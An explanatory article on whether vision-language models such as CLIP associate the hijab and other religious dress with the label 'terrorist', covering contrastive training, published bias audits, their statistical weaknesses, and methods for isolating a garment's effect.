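# Religious dress as a proxy for bias in vision-language models

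## How a vision-language model learns to associate clothing with words

Religious dress is clothing with religious meaning for many who wear it, such as a headscarf, a turban or a nun's habit. A vision-language model is an AI model that learns from images and text together. Some match pictures with captions, some answer questions about a picture, and some produce a picture from a written description. As they learn, these models pick up links between what people wear and the words that describe people. Many of these links are harmless, such as the one between a white veil and "wedding". Others connect a garment with a judgement about the person wearing it. For instance, *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models* (2023) reports that a model was more likely to match images of women in a hijab with the label "terrorist".

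The hijab is a headscarf that some Muslim women wear to cover the hair and neck but not the face. The niqab also covers the face, except for the eyes, and the burqa covers the whole body, with a mesh to see through. A turban is a long cloth wound around the head. Many Sikh men wear one as an article of faith, while some men in parts of Asia and Africa wear one more for reasons of region or custom. A nun's habit is the robe and veil of a Christian religious order.

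People wear these garments for different reasons, and a photograph shows very little about why. Muslims disagree about whether their religion requires the hijab. Iran and the Taliban government of Afghanistan compel women to cover their hair, while several European countries restrict face veils in public. Elsewhere, a woman may wear a scarf out of faith, family habit, fashion, or a mixture of these. A headscarf in a photograph doesn't establish the wearer's religion either, since headscarves were common among women in many parts of Europe until the later twentieth century.

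### Learning from captions

OpenAI's CLIP is a good model to start with because many later systems contain parts of it and its training is simple enough to follow step by step. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe how they gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to train it. They looked for texts that contained any of 500,000 search terms, a list built around every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. Nobody labelled the pictures by hand, and the text that accompanied each picture online served as its caption.

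The team first tried to train a model to predict each caption word for word. That was slow, so they switched to the easier task of deciding which caption belongs to which image.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image or the text. The two embeddings have the same length, so CLIP can compare them using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely they point in the same direction.

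Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. The model compares every image in the batch with every caption, which gives 32,768 matched pairings and just over a billion unmatched ones. It then adjusts both encoders so that the cosine similarity of the matched pairings goes up and that of the unmatched ones goes down. For an image x with its own caption t, the quantity to minimise is

−log [ exp(s(x, t)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x, t′)/τ) ]

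where s is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all captions t′ in the batch, and τ is a "temperature", a number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. A second term of the same form runs from each caption to all the images, and the loss averages the two. Researchers call this contrastive training.

A vision-language model learns to associate scarves with words without anyone telling it what a scarf is. If certain words appear with pictures of scarves more often than with other pictures, training moves the embeddings of those words and pictures closer together because this lowers the loss.

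What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the captions. OpenAI did not release its image-caption pairs, so researchers often study LAION-400M, an open collection of about the same size. Its captions are alt text, the description that a web page stores for readers who cannot see the image. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, review research finding that alt text often omits the main information, is stuffed with file names, or relies on stereotypes. They also searched the collection for the word "nun" and found 16,766 captions, 16.4% of which had a term from a short list of sexual and offensive words in the caption or the web address. The figure surely includes some innocent pages, because the list contains "hot" and "adult" and the search was a plain string match, but a model trained on this collection still learns about nuns partly from pornography.

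LAION-400M contains only image-text pairs to which an existing CLIP model gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. That model's associations therefore influenced which examples later models learned from.

### Labelling and searching with words the user chooses

After training, the same comparison can be used to classify images. The user puts each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns these sentences into embeddings, and the model computes the cosine similarity between each one and the image's embedding, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The label with the largest share becomes the classification. Because the model can only choose from the labels it is given, it will classify a photograph of a florist as "criminal" or "terrorist" if those are the only two options.

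Searching runs in the opposite direction, from words to pictures. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, embed a phrase such as "a photo of a terrorist" and retrieve the 100 nearest pictures from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face photographs balanced by race and gender. The search returns 100 faces for any phrase, so only their composition is informative. A phrase with no tie to any group should return a roughly even mix.

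A model associates a word with one kind of image when it gives that word a higher score, or produces it more often, for that kind than for others. Hamidieh and colleagues measure this by taking the average similarity between a phrase and the images of one group, subtracting the average for everyone else, and dividing by the standard deviation across all images. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, so similarities between the two cluster near zero, which makes raw scores hard to interpret. Even a large association doesn't show which part of the image is responsible for it.

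### Why a rare pairing can produce a strong association

Contrastive training can teach a model to link a hijab with "terrorist" even if few pictures of hijabs have that word in their captions.

Imagine a guessing game with one image and a pile of captions. One caption came with the image and the rest are random. Someone who knew all the frequencies would bet on a caption t in proportion to p(t | x)/p(t), that is, how often t goes with this image divided by how often it turns up anyway. A caption that turns up everywhere is a weak bet even when it fits, since it could easily be one of the random ones. The loss is lowest when the model's bets agree with these, and that happens when

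score(x, t) = log [ p(x, t) / (p(x) p(t)) ] + constant.

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) popularised this type of loss. It gives the basic result and shows that it holds for any number of random alternatives. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) restates the result for CLIP's two-way loss. The expression after the equals sign is the pointwise mutual information. It is zero if the image and text occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and it grows as they occur together more often than that. It does not depend on how common the combination is in absolute terms.

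The formula concerns whole images and whole captions, but the arithmetic is the same for counts of images that show a hijab and captions that contain a given word. In an invented dataset of 1,000,000 captioned images, 20,000 show a hijab. The word "terrorist" occurs in 200 captions, 40 of which belong to hijab images. The word "woman", included for contrast, occurs in 300,000 captions, 12,000 of which belong to hijab images.

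| Word | Share of all captions | Share of captions on hijab images | Ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrorist" | 0.02% | 0.2% | 10 | 2.30 |
| "woman" | 30% | 60% | 2 | 0.69 |

"Terrorist" appears ten times as often with hijab images as with images overall, though only 0.2% of hijab images have it. "Woman" appears with 300 times as many hijab images but scores lower, because it is only twice as frequent with them as it is overall. *OODBench* (2026) gives the general rule that when a model compares several candidate captions for one image, the ideal score ranks them by the log of the ratio between each caption's frequency with that image and its frequency overall. Given only these two labels for a picture of a woman in a hijab, an ideally trained model would give "terrorist" a share of 10/(10 + 2), or 83%.

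One could correct for this by adding back the logarithm of each word's frequency. Uesaka and colleagues include this term in the classifier they analyse, and in the invented example it would cut the share of "terrorist" to about 0.3%. The standard way of labelling with CLIP leaves it out. The correction would go in the classifier's bias term, and Radford and colleagues describe their classifier as having none.

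The example also shows that a strong score can come from little data. By chance, we would expect 4 of the 200 "terrorist" captions to accompany hijab images. The images for the other 36 could be near-copies of a single news photograph.

Real models fall short of the ideal. Uesaka and colleagues point out that training may not find the best solution, and that a similarity between two lists of numbers can't express every pattern of co-occurrence. The formula gives the direction in which training pushes a model, but experiments are needed to show whether real models move that way.

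A vision-language model's associations seem to follow the co-occurrence of words in its training captions rather closely, at least for objects. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) computed the log ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence for pairs of words in LAION-400M captions, then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object with an accessory. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised the object more often when the pair had a higher log ratio. The correlation between log ratio and accuracy was 0.97, and accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the top and bottom 5% of pairs. Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of unlikely companion objects into ordinary photographs, which lowered accuracy by up to 10%.

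The closest evidence about people comes from Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025). *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* uses automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of people throughout the collection. In images whose alt text contains any of 63 crime words, including "terrorist", people perceived as Middle Eastern appear about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict (206% more). People perceived as Black appear 51% more often than expected, and people perceived as White appear 22% less often. In a separate test, how often words occur with pictures of women or men predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias across words in CLIP models.

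That is good evidence that skewed captions lead to skewed scores, but it doesn't show the same for the hijab. The attempt to repeat the prediction for race was inconclusive, because too few of the words occur with people who are not White. The labels cover perceived race and gender but not dress, and a classifier may use dress as a cue when labelling somebody as Middle Eastern. Alt text also describes a whole image, so a crime word may refer to the event, or to a man standing next to a woman in a headscarf.

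### What chat models and image generators take over

Other systems reuse CLIP's encoders. Chat models such as LLaVA, for example, use its image encoder. Qu and Xie explain that the encoder turns the picture into features, a connector translates those into a form that a language model can process, and developers then train the connector and language model on questions and answers. The chat model doesn't use CLIP's list of labels or cosine scores. Whatever CLIP learned about headscarves can affect the answer only through the image features, and it mixes with what the language model learned from text and from later training. A finding about CLIP is therefore a reason to test the chat models built on it, but they still need to be tested directly.

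Some of the dependence on co-occurrence carries over to LLaVA. Qu and Xie found that its accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks also rises with the log ratio of the words involved, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62. LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" when a question joined two things that often occur together, whether or not that was correct. They did not test questions about people's clothing, but this tendency is concerning because users may ask such a system whether the woman in a picture is dangerous.

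Newer chat models often use SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) lists Kimi 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL as examples, and versions of SigLIP 2 rank highest in the comparison of image encoders in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that SigLIP replaces CLIP's choice among many captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pairing of image and caption. SigLIP 2 adds further training objectives. The argument about rare pairings also applies to the yes-or-no version, because *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that the same log ratio minimises both losses, up to an offset and a scale.

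Other current models have no separate image encoder. According to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), Gemma 4 12B has none, while its sibling Gemma 4 26B-A4B still does. A model that learns purely by predicting text is trained instead to match the plain probability of a word given the image. On the invented data, that would be 0.2% for "terrorist" on a hijab picture, and far higher for "woman". Such a model can still learn the link, but its training does less to push the rare word to the top of the ranking.

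Image generators use the other half of CLIP, the text encoder, to convert the user's description into a form that can guide the image. *EDITOR* (2025) lists one CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, two such encoders in a later model, and the same two alongside T5, a text-only language model, in another. Qwen-Image uses the full vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL for this step, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). An association between clothing and words can lead a generator to add clothing the user didn't request, or to add a particular setting when the description includes the word "hijab".

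### Three ways in which a garment can matter

Suppose an audit finds that a model gives pictures with a hijab a higher score for "terrorist", as the invented numbers would lead one to expect. Quite different processes inside the model could produce that result.

The model may have learned to recognise Muslim or Middle Eastern women partly by their dress, including the scarf, and to link the label with that group. In that case, other signs of the group, such as a mosque behind the woman, should raise the score too. The more clearly these other signs identify the group, the less removing the scarf should lower the score.

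Alternatively, the model may associate a headscarf directly with a hostile label, without first associating it with a religion or region. This will happen if the captions around pictures of covered hair are hostile often enough. A Polish grandmother in a kerchief might then score higher for that label than her bareheaded neighbour.

Under either mechanism, the hijab is a proxy feature, meaning a visible feature that the model uses in place of group membership. Changing it therefore changes the model's output about the person.

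The remaining possibility is that the scarf only appears alongside the real cause. Suppose 10,000 of the invented collection's million images are photographs from war zones, 2,000 of them show a hijab, and all 200 "terrorist" captions come from this set. Suppose also that the word is equally common in war photographs with and without a scarf, at 2%. Then 40 of the captions are on hijab images and 160 are on the others, the same totals that produced the tenfold ratio. Here the whole association comes from the setting, and none of the other 18,000 hijab pictures has a "terrorist" caption. Bhalla and colleagues found a real, milder case in CIFAR100, a standard set of small labelled pictures, where "woman" is associated with "swimwear" because so many of the women pictured are wearing it.

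If a model perfectly separated a headscarf from the rubble around it in training images, a woman in a hijab in front of a plain wall would get no higher score for "terrorist" than anyone else in front of that wall. An encoder that separates them badly will transfer some of the war zone's associations to the scarf, making the scarf a proxy feature. All three mechanisms can operate in one model at once, and an audit that only compares average scores cannot tell them apart.

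Contrastive training learns cultural signals and stereotypes in the same way. Garments convey cultural signals, meaning information about practice, place, occasion or affiliation, and a model that could not connect a hijab with Islam would be missing something true. A stereotype is a trait that someone ascribes to a person because of perceived group membership, without regard to differences among members. Girrbach and colleagues ranked topics by log ratio, using machine-written descriptions of the people in LAION-400M. The topic "islam" ranked first for people perceived as Middle Eastern, at 2.30 for women and 1.57 for men. The second topic for men was "firearms & weapons", at 1.40. The formula treats both topics the same way, and deciding which inferences are stereotypes takes evidence about the people themselves, which co-occurrence counts do not contain.

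## What audits of CLIP found about the hijab and the label "terrorist"

The claim that CLIP links the hijab with "terrorist" rests on a small part of one workshop paper, *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models*, by Abhishek Mandal, Suzanne Little and Susan Leavy. They were measuring how gender bias differs between world regions and came across the headscarf while looking into one of their results. Larger audits have found strong links between "terrorist" and both Middle Eastern faces and pictures related to Islam, but none of them compared people with and without a scarf.

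### Scores for men and women from nine regions

The Dublin team searched Google Images for "man" and "woman" in a language of each region, using a VPN so that each search appeared to come from a country there. For West Asia and North Africa, they searched in Arabic from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and for South-East Asia, in Indonesian from Indonesia. They kept 70 pictures for each word in each region, 1,260 in total.

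They then computed CLIP's cosine similarity between every picture and ten phrases, each made of "An image of" and a term. Five terms were positive (trustworthy, educated, smart, confident, achiever) and five were negative (criminal, terrorist, gangster, drug addict, fraud). "Terrorist" scored highest for women from West Asia and North Africa and for women from South-East Asia. The team noted that Islam is the main religion in both regions.

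The appendix of *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models* gives the average score for each word. The last two columns below, calculated from those scores, show how far the score for "terrorist" exceeds the average for the other nine words.

| Region of search | "Terrorist", women | "Terrorist", men | Lead over other words, women | Lead over other words, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Asia and North Africa | 0.242 | 0.229 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
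| South-East Asia | 0.234 | 0.209 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| Latin America | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| South Asia | 0.214 | 0.213 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| North America | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| East Asia | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.196 | 0.202 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Western Europe | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

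These small differences matter when CLIP chooses a label, because the released models divide each score by a temperature of about 0.01 before turning the scores into shares. Pictures of women from West Asia and North Africa average 0.242 for "terrorist" and 0.203 for "trustworthy". If these were the only two options, CLIP would give "terrorist" a share of about 98% for a picture with exactly those scores. For pictures of men from Western Europe, both words average 0.197.

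The regional association is therefore large, but the hijab explains most of it poorly. In West Asia and North Africa, pictures of women score higher than pictures of men on all ten words, and the gap is slightly bigger for "trustworthy" (0.014) than for "terrorist" (0.013). "Terrorist" leads the other words by almost the same amount for both sexes. Men don't wear the hijab, so something else must produce the association in their pictures, which could be facial features, beards, the setting, or the headcloths that some men in the Gulf wear. Except for beards, the same things could produce much of the association in the pictures of women.

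South-East Asia fits the hijab explanation better. The lead there is 0.042 for women and 0.026 for men, and many Indonesian women wear a headscarf, but the team didn't record how many of the women in their pictures wore one. The lead is also about 0.01 bigger for women than for men in the North American pictures, where few of the women are likely to be wearing a hijab.

The team summarizes its results as a "trend", which is the sum of the five positive scores minus the sum of the five negative ones. They report a trend of −0.08 for men from West Asia and North Africa and −0.04 for women, but the word scores in the appendix add up to −0.070 for men and −0.066 for women, which are practically equal. If the reported figures were right, they would count heavily against the hijab as the main cause, because men would be getting the more negative treatment.

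The mismatch arises mainly because the published table gives the women's negative total as 1.00, while the five scores sum to 1.024. The totals may have been capped at 1, since no entry in the table exceeds 1.00 and the entries for men in male-dominated occupations are exactly 1.00 in seven of the nine regions. In another error, the table shows Western European women as neutral, although their word scores give −0.022.

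### The heat map of two women

To see what drove the "terrorist" scores, the team gave CLIP an image and the question "Who is the terrorist?", then drew a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most. Because CLIP can't write an answer, the team treated the bright area of the map as its answer.

They made the map with Grad-CAM, a method that Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016. An image encoder produces many grids of numbers, called feature maps, and each one records where in the picture a learned feature is present. Grad-CAM starts from a score y, in this case the match between the image and the question. It computes how much y would change if each cell of each feature map changed slightly. For feature map Aᵏ, with Z cells, it averages these gradients into one weight:

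αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

A feature that pushes the score up gets a positive weight. The heat map is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The software then stretches this small grid over the picture and colours it in.

*Gender Bias in Multimodal Models* shows its hijab result for a single image of two women from West Asia and North Africa. The woman on the left wears a hijab, the other does not, and the map is brighter on the left. The team write that images of women in a hijab "are more likely to be associated with the label 'terrorist'", but they report no scores, counts or rates for women with and without one.

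One image can't support a general claim about the hijab. The two women also differ in face, expression, pose and lighting, all of which could affect the map, and the woman on the left might have been brighter for any question. An obvious check would have been to ask "Who is the teacher?" about the same picture. If the same woman had lit up, the original map would not be evidence that the model associates the hijab with terrorism.

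The question also implies that one of the women is a terrorist. Grad-CAM shows which areas of a picture raise its score, however low that score is, and programs usually rescale the colours so that the strongest area is always bright. A map can therefore highlight a "terrorist" even when CLIP gives the picture a very low score for that word.

The Grad-CAM map also can't separate a scarf from the face inside it very well. The team list their image encoder as "ViT-L/32", a version that OpenAI never released, so it is unclear which model they used. If the 32 is right, the encoder divides a standard 224 by 224 pixel picture into a grid of 7 by 7 squares, and one square could easily cover both a cheek and the edge of a scarf. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for an older type of network, and other attribution methods suit encoders like this one better.

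Another heat map covers faces from eight regions. The team cite it as evidence that women from the two mainly Muslim regions are more likely to get the label, but its caption describes the "same pattern for images of men and women". This agrees with the word scores and is another reason to doubt that the scarf explains the regional result.

The picture of the two women is weak evidence that CLIP associates the hijab itself with terrorism, but I would treat it as a reason to run an experiment.

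### The link to gender equality

The team also compared their results with the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index, which measures how close countries are to equality between women and men. They report that regions with lower scores show a larger "gender difference" in CLIP. This is the part of the paper that seems to connect the model's bias with conditions in society, so its arithmetic is worth checking.

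With nine regions, one can test a correlation r by computing

t = r √(7 / (1 − r²))

and comparing the result with a t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom.

| Word list | Correlation | Reported p-value | p-value for nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative words | −0.62 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Adjectives | −0.84 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Occupations | −0.78 | 0.0012 | 0.013 |

The reported p-values can't all be right, since a correlation of −0.78 cannot have a smaller p-value than one of −0.84 from the same number of regions. Two of the p-values are about ten times too small, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. The correlation for the list of positive and negative words, which includes "terrorist", is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

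The bigger problem with that correlation is how the team measured "gender difference". For each region, they added up the scores for all ten words, separately for men and women, and took the absolute difference between the totals. A higher score for "trustworthy" therefore counts the same way as a higher score for "terrorist". Women from West Asia and North Africa score 0.050 higher than men on the positive words and 0.046 higher on the negative ones, and the measure adds these two gaps together. It reflects how well the pictures match the whole list of words, which could depend simply on how many of the pictures are clear portraits. The correlation can't show that CLIP has more negative associations with women from less equal countries.

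### "Terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces

The evidence for an association with Middle Eastern people is much stronger. Hamidieh and colleagues used FairFace photographs and a list of 374 words, called So-B-IT, to test OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion image-text pairs from the LAION project. Their score, C-ASC, measures how many standard deviations a group's average similarity to a phrase lies above everyone else's. Among the crime words, "terrorist" had the strongest association with Middle Eastern faces, at 1.05. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Middle Eastern face would match "terrorist" better than a randomly chosen other face nearly four times in five. The top crime words for other groups scored much lower: 0.32 for White faces ("psychopath"), 0.37 for Black faces ("felon") and 0.40 for East Asian faces ("abnormal").

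FairFace consists of close-up photographs of faces, so Hamidieh and colleagues argue that any association with them must come from the model's own biases. This is true in the sense that a face is no evidence of terrorism, but a close-up can still show a beard, a turban or the front of a headscarf. The dataset has labels for race, gender and age but not for clothing, so the score of 1.05 may include some effect of dress.

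The gender results suggest that the hijab can't be the main cause here either. "Terrorist" was the crime word most associated with men, at 0.75. Because FairFace has only two gender categories, the score for women must be −0.75. This is an average over all racial groups, so it doesn't rule out a higher score for Middle Eastern women. But when the team retrieved the pictures closest to "terrorist", most showed Middle Eastern men.

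They also tested DebiasCLIP, which Hugo Berg and colleagues designed to reduce gender bias in CLIP. It adds a few learned tokens to the text query. During training, a second model predicts a person's gender from the similarity scores, and the tokens are adjusted until those predictions are no longer reliable. Compared with OpenAI's original CLIP, DebiasCLIP associated "terrorist" more strongly with Middle Eastern men and less strongly with Middle Eastern women, which widened the gap between them.

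DebiasCLIP also had the least gender bias and the most racial bias of the four models in the audit, averaged over all words. This suggests that fixing one bias can worsen another, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing. The original model was a ViT-B/32, while DebiasCLIP was a ViT-B/16, which cuts pictures into smaller squares. The results for "terrorist" appear only in charts, without numbers.

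An average over many words can hide a severe problem with one of them. OpenCLIP, which scored 1.05, had the least racial bias of the four models by the same overall measure.

### Pictures of Islam and of Arab people

In *Multi-Modal Bias*, Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) introduced MMBias, a test that covers religion directly. They searched Flickr with 10 to 12 keywords for each of 14 groups, had people remove unsuitable results, and kept 250 pictures per group. They then used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 version of CLIP to compare the pictures with 60 positive and 60 negative words.

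"Terrorist" was the closest word to the Arab pictures and the second closest to the Islam pictures, after "impoverished". "Extremist" and "oppression" were also among the closest words for both groups. The closest words to the Christian pictures were "saint", "saintly" and "blessing".

To measure the gap between two groups, they scored each picture by subtracting its average similarity to the positive words from its average similarity to the negative ones. They then divided the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores in both groups combined. The result, which can't exceed 2 when the groups are the same size, was 1.72 for Muslim against Christian pictures and 1.28 for Arab against American ones. At 1.72, the groups barely overlap. Again assuming a bell curve, a random Muslim picture would score as more negative than a random Christian one about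 99 times in 100.

Christianity scores well partly because of the test's choice of words. "Saint" and "blessing" count as positive, but they are also ordinary words for what Christian pictures show. This can't explain why "terrorist" ranks so high for Islam. The gaps between Muslim and Hindu pictures (1.65) and between Muslim and Buddhist pictures (1.62) were also almost as large as the gap between Muslim and Christian pictures. Muslim and Jewish pictures differed by only 0.47, because CLIP matched both with negative words.

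These sets of pictures differ in many ways besides clothing. A Flickr search for Islam can return mosques, crowds and protests as well as women in headscarves, and the comparison uses the whole of each picture. Religion and nationality also overlap. When Janghorbani and de Melo plotted CLIP's embeddings, most groups formed separate clusters, but the Islam and Arab pictures were mixed together.

The researchers also found similar biases when they tested CLIP's text and image encoders separately. With written phrases such as "This is a Muslim person" in place of pictures, the gap between Muslim and Christian was 1.48, and between Arab and American it was 1.79. CLIP's text encoder has therefore learned a negative association with Muslims and Arabs that doesn't depend on seeing a garment. In the test with pictures only, the researchers compared each group with pleasant images, such as babies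 and butterflies, and unpleasant ones, such as injury and prison. The gaps were 1.61 and 1.56.

Some of these biases also appeared in ALBEF and ViLT, two models that combine image and text differently from CLIP. Both favoured Christian over Muslim pictures, by 0.37 and 0.45 respectively. These figures are differences in the probability of a match, so they aren't comparable with CLIP's. The bias against Arab pictures almost disappeared, at 0.11 for ALBEF and −0.03 for ViLT. An association found in CLIP may therefore be weak or absent in another model.

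Janghorbani and de Melo reduced the bias by deleting 54 of the numbers in each CLIP embedding, about a tenth of the total. The Muslim–Christian gap fell from 1.72 to 0.57, while accuracy on CIFAR100 dropped only from 80.1% to 78.8%. They chose which numbers to delete based on how much each deletion lowered the bias score, so the lower score is unsurprising. These results don't show whether the same deletions would change how CLIP responds to a headscarf.

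### A "Middle East" neuron

The audits so far examine only CLIP's inputs and outputs. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied single neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder. They found the pictures that activate each neuron most and generated new pictures that activate it even more.

Many neurons in CLIP respond to one topic in several forms. A Spider-Man neuron, for example, responds to photographs of the character in costume, to drawings, and to a picture of the word "spider". Other neurons, called region neurons, respond to a part of the world, including its country names, architecture, writing, distinctive clothing and the faces of its most common ethnic group. OpenAI's summary of the research, *multimodal neurons*, mentions a "Middle East" neuron, number 1895, that is associated with terrorism.

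The researchers describe a neuron that responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror" and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that this wasn't a quirk of one neuron, they compared whole patterns of activity. They showed the encoder pictures of printed words and subtracted the average response to 10,000 English words, which removes whatever all pictures of black text on white have in common. After this subtraction, the cosine similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52. Only words containing "terror" scored higher.

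A hijab could plausibly lead CLIP to the label "terrorist" by helping to activate a neuron for the Middle East or for Islam, which could in turn raise the score for that label. The scarf would then work as a sign of group membership. But the researchers demonstrated the link between Islam and terrorism with printed words. They didn't measure how a neuron responds to a woman with and without a scarf, so it is still a guess that a hijab activates such a neuron.

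### How far the training data predict the bias

If these associations come from captions, CLIP models trained on different data should differ in bias. Hamidieh and colleagues checked LAION-400M captions for a few occupations. Among captions with "nurse" and a gendered pronoun, for instance, 69% had a female one. They did not check captions with "terrorist". Two studies from 2025 compare many models, but neither tests religion or clothing.

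Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared OpenAI's CLIP with versions of OpenCLIP that have the same design but learned from LAION data. They counted how often each model gave a FairFace portrait a crime-related label. Their measure, Max Skew, is the relative gap between two groups' rates. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is 0.5. For race, they averaged this over all pairs of groups:

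| Training data | Smaller encoder (ViT-B/32) | Larger encoder (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 1.81 | 5.28 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 1.64 | 2.76 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 1.30 | 4.02 |

In this table, switching from OpenAI's data to LAION lowers racial skew at both encoder sizes, although according to the paper's abstract the switch increases it. In a second set of photographs, which show people in scenes such as offices, the switch lowers the skew from 3.59 to 0.69 with the smaller encoder but raises it from 1.54 to 2.18 with the larger one. The paper's title also seems too strong, because on the FairFace portraits, moving to the larger encoder raised the skew by 3.47 with OpenAI's data, while changing the data changed it by at most 2.52.

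I wouldn't read much into any single figure here, because the models gave crime labels to between 3% and 13% of all portraits, and a ratio of two small rates can jump when a few pictures change category. Al Sahili and colleagues do show that data source, amount of data and model size can each change the result, but that none of them does so consistently.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) provides better evidence for the role of the data. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues tested 131 CLIP models with 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. Each of their 26 tests measures whether one group or thing is closer to pleasant than to unpleasant words or pictures, using the same kind of effect size as MMBias. They then fitted a regression to all 3,406 results to see which features of a model predict its bias.

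Training data had a significant effect on bias, while architecture, number of parameters and dataset size did not. The researchers expected the lowest bias from models trained on CC12M, a collection that replaces people's names in captions with a general word for a person, so they used it as the baseline. Models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality scored 0.61 higher, a substantial difference of about four-fifths of the standard deviation across all results. Models trained on OpenAI's data and LAION scored 0.35 and 0.33 above the baseline, so by this measure the two sources behind most of the audits above hardly differ.

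The comparison is observational, and datasets differ in many ways at once, so it can't be used to identify which captions are responsible. It covers only race, gender, age and harmless comparisons such as flowers and insects. In the tests that match pictures of people with words, as the hijab audit did, the average result for race was the reverse of the usual human bias. Pictures of African Americans were closer to pleasant words than pictures of European Americans were. A general test of pleasantness can miss an association as specific as the one between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist", so a model's score on it is a poor predictor of how that model treats a woman in a headscarf.

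## Methods for finding out whether the garment carries the association

The audits of CLIP compared photographs of different people, so they do not show whether a headscarf itself raises the score for "terrorist". To narrow down the cause, researchers can compare people by what they wear, hide part of a picture, remove a concept from the picture's embedding, or change the surroundings but not the person. Almost all of this work concerns glasses, beards, hair, animals and backgrounds. One study included head coverings under the broad label "hair covers", but none tested the hijab by itself.

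### Comparing people who do and don't cover their hair

The simplest approach is to record what people in real pictures are wearing and compare the model's output for different clothing. Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, using Casual Conversations v2, which contains videos of 5,567 people from seven countries who described their own age, gender and adornments. The team cropped the faces and had several CLIP models and BLIP-2, a later vision-language model, choose among the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard image collection, plus "people" and "face". They counted a result as harmful if most of the model's top five labels came from a list of 18 apes and monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach".

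Face masks sharply lowered the rate of harmful labels in every model. Eyewear, beards and moustaches also lowered it considerably. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the models base these labels on features such as the mouth and nose, which a mask hides. They don't name hair covers among the adornments that lowered the rate. They show the hair-cover result only in a chart, without a number, and draw no conclusion from it.

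The result for masks has another possible explanation. ImageNet's labels include "mask", "ski mask" and "gas mask", and two for sunglasses. A result counts as harmful only if three of the top five labels are animals, so correct labels for a mask can displace the animal labels even if the model's response to the face stays the same. A headscarf could have the same effect, because ImageNet also has a label for "abaya", a loose robe that some Muslim women wear. A lower rate of harmful results for hair covers therefore wouldn't show that a model treats the wearers better.

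A higher rate of harmful labels for people who cover their hair would also be hard to interpret, since they differ from people who don't in other ways. One of the CLIP models gave harmful labels to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men. If women made up 80% of the people with hair covers and 50% of everyone else, the rates would be 51.5% and 42.5%, a gap of 9 percentage points, even if the covers had no effect. Skin tone could distort the comparison even more, because the average rate was 72.9% for the darkest skin tones and 21.6% for lighter ones.

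"Hair cover" is also a wider category than religious dress, and the paper's introduction gives hats as an example of an adornment. A crop around the face cuts off much of a scarf. The harmful labels are all animals, so even an exact figure would not measure how often a model applies labels such as "terrorist" or "oppressed".

FACET, a test collection of 32,000 images showing 50,000 people, has a more specific label. Trained annotators marked who was wearing a headscarf, about 2,000 people in all. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) added this label because of an earlier finding that a model predicted "hijab" far more often for faces with lighter skin. Nobody had recorded whether the people in those photographs were wearing a hijab, so the gap could have been a bias or correct recognition.

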